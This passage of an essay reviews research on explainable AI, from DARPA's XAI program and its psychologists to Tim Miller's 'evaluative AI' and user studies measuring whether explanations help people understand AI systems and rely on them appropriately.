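Participants who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (*p* = .005). People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, did better than those who saw none (*p* = .012), while the evidence that the maps helped was weaker (*p* = .086). People also learned different things from the two explanations. The agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed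 that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, ten had seen the maps.

The predictions were much less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At another, everyone who saw only the reward bars was wrong. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while a member of the control group could guess correctly that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

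The same explanations therefore led to the best descriptions of the agent and, in some situations, the worst predictions of its behavior. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have reached a much simpler and possibly wrong conclusion. The game was also deliberately simple, and 78 percent of participants had at least ten hours' experience with similar games, so the results might differ for more complex systems or less experienced users.

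In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, a later summary of their work for DARPA, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues concluded that no single explanation suited every person and situation. They then changed what people did with the explanations by adapting the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s, in which soldiers go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Participants predicted the agent's actions, watched them, and answered questions about the reasons for them. In a test with a different game and agent, those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without the procedure. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

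Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from how people worked through them. Dodge and colleagues came to see explainable AI as a kind of education rather than the delivery of a finished product. Developers judging explanations by their own intuition would have had little chance of reaching this conclusion, which is close to the psychology team's view of explanation as exploration.

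### Explanations built from theory

Miller's other demand was harder to meet on DARPA's timetable, because the theory would arrive after most developers had chosen their methods. Bidders had to submit their first ideas for an explanation interface by November 2016, six months before the program began. The psychologists' draft review was due six months after the start, when developers were already supposed to demonstrate working systems, and the final version was due six months after that.

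The work of Hoffman's team could still affect how researchers tested their explanations. Anderson and colleagues based their end-of-session question partly on the team's 2018 paper on measurement. But their two kinds of explanation came from earlier work in machine learning, and their principles for presenting them came from Kulesza's research on interfaces.

Several developers brought theories of their own, according to Gunning and Aha. Oregon State based its interface on a theory of how people forage for information. The Palo Alto Research Center wanted its system and users to agree on the meaning of terms before using them in explanations. Raytheon BBN drew on theories of argument and teaching, and its system explained why it had ruled out other answers, which is a form of contrast. Rutgers came closest to Miller's ideal of an algorithm derived from research on people. Its method, Bayesian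 teaching, uses models of human learning to choose the examples most likely to lead a person to the AI's conclusion. Gunning and Aha mention no theory of how people explain or learn for other teams, such as Texas A&M's, which combined simpler models with heat maps.

Hoffman himself was dissatisfied with the state of the field while the program was still running. In *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, slides for an October 2019 talk, Hoffman (2019) objected that visualizations such as heat maps do not show what a machine "pays attention to". The objection also applies to work within the program, where Oregon State had told its participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description is easy to understand, but it invites people to imagine a gaze, whereas the map records only how much an output changes when the input changes.

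Hoffman also complained that researchers had forgotten the lessons of the later expert systems and of tutoring programs, and that they focused on local explanations, which account for one decision at a time. He thought these did not address the core problem of getting machines to reason flexibly from knowledge of the world. "Good luck with that!" he added. Solving that problem would require a different kind of AI, which no explanation interface could supply. His complaint about local explanations is fairer, since DARPA had asked for explanations of a system's overall strengths and weaknesses as well as of single decisions.

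A developer team produced the best example of what DARPA had wanted from theory. In a 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues present a computational model of how people read saliency maps. They acknowledge funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory without naming the XAI program, but Shafto's role in the program makes it the likely source.

They assumed that people expect an AI to see what they see, and that people judge a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. Suppose an AI labels an image either "toaster" or "quill", and a user has to guess which. The model starts with the probability that people give each label without a map, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

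*P*(label | map) ∝ *P*(label) × exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

"Similarity" is the overlap between the AI's map and the area people circle as important for a label, and λ sets how quickly a poor match counts against that label. In an example with invented numbers, 70 percent of people choose "toaster" and 30 percent choose "quill" before they see a map. If the map has a similarity of 0.9 to the area circled for "quill" and 0.4 to the area circled for "toaster", and λ is 5, the model predicts that 84 percent will choose "quill" after seeing it.

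Yang and colleagues tested the model with 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed the AI's labels without maps, and another of 46 guessed with them. The maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it slightly when the AI was right. This fits Turek's lesson and suggests that it holds because people already expect the AI to be right, so they learn most from a map that highlights something odd.

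Across the images, the model's predicted rates of correct guessing correlated at 0.86 with the actual rates. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, and the figure probably overstates how well the part of the theory about explanations works. The model includes the guesses people made about the same images without maps, and those alone would predict correct guesses where the AI was right and incorrect ones where it was wrong. A fairer, preregistered test compared the full model with one that used only those guesses. The full model, which also compares maps, predicted people's answers significantly better.

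This work meets both of Miller's demands because it starts from established psychology and tests the result on people. But it covers only saliency maps and a choice between two labels, and developers still need to run user studies. The researchers used drawings from 137 people to obtain the circled areas for these 89 images.

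## What did Miller do with Gunning and DARPA's psychologists, and how did the critique change?

Miller wrote only one short article with David Gunning, *XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the field to readers of the journal *Science Robotics* that December. Their four co-authors were Mark Stefik of the Palo Alto Research Center, which had a team in DARPA's program; Jaesik Choi; Guang-Zhong Yang; and Simone Stumpf, who had worked on Kulesza's song recommender study.

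They wrote that a developer looking for faults, a judge, an intelligence analyst and a policy-maker checking for fairness may each need a different explanation. An effective explanation must take into account what its audience already knows. Miller had made the same complaint in 2017, but as an accusation. They also admitted that the field had no common way to measure whether users found an explainable system more intelligible than an ordinary one.

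They listed as open questions whether research should start from computers or from people, citing Miller's survey, and whether a system should consider what its users don't know. Miller had already answered both questions in print. They also asked how to explain a system's competence, including its blind spots, which are the kinds of solution it can never find. The article does not mention contrast and selection, the two findings from Miller's survey that a developer could use most directly.

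Miller does not seem to have held any role in DARPA's program. Clancey did not name him among the psychology team's four main members, and the *Science Robotics* article and the slides for a talk Miller gave in July 2021 list only his post at the University of Melbourne. In that talk, he recommended the psychology team's measures of explanation to AI researchers. He also told them that science understood well how people generate, select and evaluate explanations, and that his own group had applied these insights "with good results!" Within two years he was much less satisfied with this approach.

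### Explaining to oneself

The psychologists had meanwhile turned to abduction, an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) proposed studying explanation as a process in which a person meets something surprising, thinks of hypotheses that might account for it and judges how plausible each one is. Miller joined Hoffman and Clancey for a journal article on the same idea, *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* (2022). They objected that much research assumed a simple sequence in which the system produces an explanation, the user understands it and performance improves. They wanted designers to begin with evidence about how people work out what a complex system is doing.

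Miller, Clancey and the other three psychologists then condensed the lessons of the field into twelve principles. The first, addressed to developers in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023), is "Explain unto others in such a way as to help them explain to themselves." Suppose an image classifier mistakes a turtle for a rifle, an error no person would make. Even with a heat map, the user has to form an idea of what went wrong and test it on other pictures. The second and fourth principles follow from this. Explanation is exploratory, and it takes repeated interaction, partly because a system that keeps learning may behave differently next month.

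Miller's 2019 survey describes explanation mainly as an explainer conveying causes to an explainee, whereas in the 2023 paper users mostly work out the explanation themselves from material the system supplies. A developer who accepts the later view cannot judge an explanation by its text alone and has to let users try test cases on the system.

Hoffman and colleagues called the older approach "spoon feeding" and attributed it to a computer science point of view. But that approach closely matches the descriptive model the psychology team had drawn up for DARPA, so this was partly self-criticism. They also gave up the idea in that model that trust would settle at an appropriate level. Their third principle is that trust is always in flux and can collapse when a system fails in a way no human would.

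The 2019 findings still hold, but only under some conditions. Contrasts still help, but perhaps only users who already know how the system normally behaves. The right amount of detail depends on the user. Experts may be satisfied with a few main causes because they can fill in the links between them, while novices may need more. This makes it hard to defend a general rule that an explanation should cite one or two causes.

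The paper reports no new experiment. It bases its first principle on studies of how students learn physics and on a large collection of cases in which people explained complex systems to each other. It concedes that self-explanation can be brief and superficial, and that some users just want to get on with their jobs. The seventh principle is a warning that people may not engage with explanations at all.

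### Explained recommendations

*Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes a study that had already raised this problem. A team including Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft gave 11 of the company's AI professionals two popular tools that chart what a model has learned. The professionals often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 machine learning professionals found similar confusion. The article quotes Miller's line about the inmates as a diagnosis, but the line fits this result badly because the participants were AI professionals using tools made for people like them.

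Miller went further in his own reassessment, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he argued that the problem was giving people a recommendation and then defending it. Some people over-rely on such a system and accept its wrong advice, while others under-rely on it and reject advice that is right. He thought both errors often come from fixation, in which a person looks for evidence about one hypothesis without considering others.

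Miller drew on several experiments. Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. They then tried "cognitive forcing", for example by making people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance slightly, but performance did not improve significantly and participants liked it least. In other studies, people who read explanations became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Miller's group had also given expert board gamers an AI assistant, and many engaged with neither its recommendations nor its explanations.

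Miller acknowledged that some studies had found benefits, and that much of the research on lack of engagement used ordinary participants with little at stake. Later evidence suggests that the problem persists even with experts and difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians decided how to treat patients in six complex written cases. No form of AI support significantly changed the quality of their decisions, although an analysis of past cases had associated the model's recommendations with better outcomes than clinicians' choices.

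### A diagnosis under both designs

Miller called his alternative "evaluative AI". The system gives evidence for and against whichever hypotheses a person wants to consider, without necessarily recommending any. He based it on abduction and on a theory that Gary Klein, later one of DARPA's psychologists, had developed with colleagues by studying expert decision makers. In Klein's account, experts use intuition to narrow the options and then examine them one by one. Miller also cited Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

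Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor classify a skin lesion into one of seven categories. Under the usual design, the program might recommend basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and point out that the lesion is on the patient's back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. If the doctor asks why it is not melanoma, the program cites whatever evidence favours carcinoma over melanoma.

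Under the evaluative design, the program highlights three of the seven diagnoses as plausible and the doctor picks one to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, she sees the same four points in its favour. She also sees the evidence against it, which is that the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. She can then ask for the evidence on melanoma and compare the two before deciding.

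This changed how Miller saw contrastive explanation, which in 2019 had been his leading example of what AI could learn from people. He came to describe its usual form as a way of persuading someone to accept a recommendation, because it gives only the reasons for the machine's answer and against the others. He kept the idea but wanted systems to explain the trade-off between any two options the user chose. His publication list at the University of Queensland, where he now works, includes a 2025 paper titled *Improving tactical decision-making through multiobjective contrastive explanations*.

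The proposal also partly addresses the worry about persuasive explanations, because a program that must show the evidence against an answer is less able to make that answer look stronger than it is. But highlighting three diagnoses out of seven is still a mild recommendation, and the doctor may never ask about the other four, even if one of them is right.

Miller limited the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He expected it to take users more effort than a recommendation would, and he saw a real risk that people who ignore explanations would ignore evidence too.

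### Do people decide better?

The first controlled test came from Miller's own group. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, a program calculated a "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

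Here *h* is the hypothesis and *x* is the feature. In an invented example, 60 percent of high-priced houses have top-quality construction and 15 percent of other houses do, so the ratio is 4. The weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.4, and because it is positive it counts in favour of "high". A feature that is rarer among high-priced houses than among others gets a negative weight, which counts against "high".

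One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers scored participants' probabilities using the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, so lower is better.

| | Prediction with evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
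|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The evaluative group had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups and took no longer. The second column helps to explain why. Hiding the prediction alone reduced over-reliance but caused under-reliance, and showing evidence on every price avoided most of that under-reliance.

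However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with the first group, the evaluative group lost 6.6 percentage points on the houses the program got right. It gained at most 20.6 points on those it got wrong (at most, because someone who rejects one wrong price can still choose another). If those rates held for a program with accuracy *a*, the gain and the loss would balance when

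6.6*a* = 20.6(1 − *a*)

which gives an *a* of about 0.76. Above that accuracy, and perhaps well below it, people would get more answers right with the recommendation. Users would probably adjust to a program that was rarely wrong, so this is only a rough guide, but many decision aids in such experiments are right about three quarters of the time.

Le and colleagues also had 95 new participants explain their choices in writing. The evaluative group mentioned the evidence more often than the others did on 10 of the 12 houses, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium" for one house whose true price was "high", because the evidence strongly favored "medium". The researchers called this deceptive evidence. Hiding the model's recommendation cannot remove it, because the same model that would have made the wrong recommendation also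 produces the evidence.

An independent test was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) paid 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual and earned a larger bonus for better estimates.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
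|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The evaluative group did worst on average, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants in this group had to click buttons to see the evidence, and 63 percent opened both sides for all four people. When explaining their decisions, participants in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6 facts on average, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. Kornowicz suggested that people were relying on the AI for some of their thinking, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

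The study is a weak test of Miller's full proposal because it had only two possible answers. Evidence for one was evidence against the other, so there were no further hypotheses to explore. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. Still, the evidence-only group saw the same material without having to click and scored better on average. If that difference is real, letting people control what they see may have done some harm, although Miller considered it an advantage.

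Miller later looked for effects of AI support that accuracy does not reveal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with AI support that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the support designs, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

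The researchers then measured how much evidence people needed before they said "yes", using a standard formula from signal detection theory:

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A high *c* means the person is reluctant to say "yes". Compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The evaluative design lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant.

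Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and argue that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. That would be a serious harm, but calling the shift a bias assumes that people's unaided threshold was right. The control group's *c* was about 1.16, far above the neutral value of zero, so the recommendations moved people towards neutrality. Where a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, the same shift might be welcome. The claim that experts are equally susceptible also needs caution, because the participants were lay people with differing knowledge of the task.

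None of these experiments used professionals making the kind of decision Miller had in mind, although his paper with the psychologists recommends testing domain experts on realistic tasks. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application his group built for his original example. Users upload an image of a skin lesion, choose one of seven diagnoses and see the evidence for and against it. The group checked that the underlying models classified images about as well as ordinary neural networks, but had not yet tested the tool with doctors. One version labels its evidence "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so doctors have to work out what each feature means from sample images.

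Evidence from outside the model may be more useful, because a source document can expose a mistake that a weight calculated by the same model may only repeat. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict and the source documents. About two thirds opened every document, and access to the documents helped people judge the AI's output whatever kind of explanation came with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. However, people chose whether to open the documents, so those who did may have been more sceptical from the start. The system also still gave a verdict, so this is not pure evaluative AI.

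Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, count only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI. One uses language models to generate evidence for and against in a conversational style. Because such models can invent evidence, Yin and colleagues propose putting the evidence into a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a starting weight, which the system adjusts for the arguments connected to it. Users can challenge any weight or add their own arguments. In the paper's medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31.

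The output is a ranked list, which brings back part of what Miller wanted to remove. In 2023 he warned that showing probabilities might make people focus on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does, and a ranking could have the same effect. Yin and colleagues reply that their ranking expresses a system's preferences, not a final decision, but they do not report testing whether users treat it that way.
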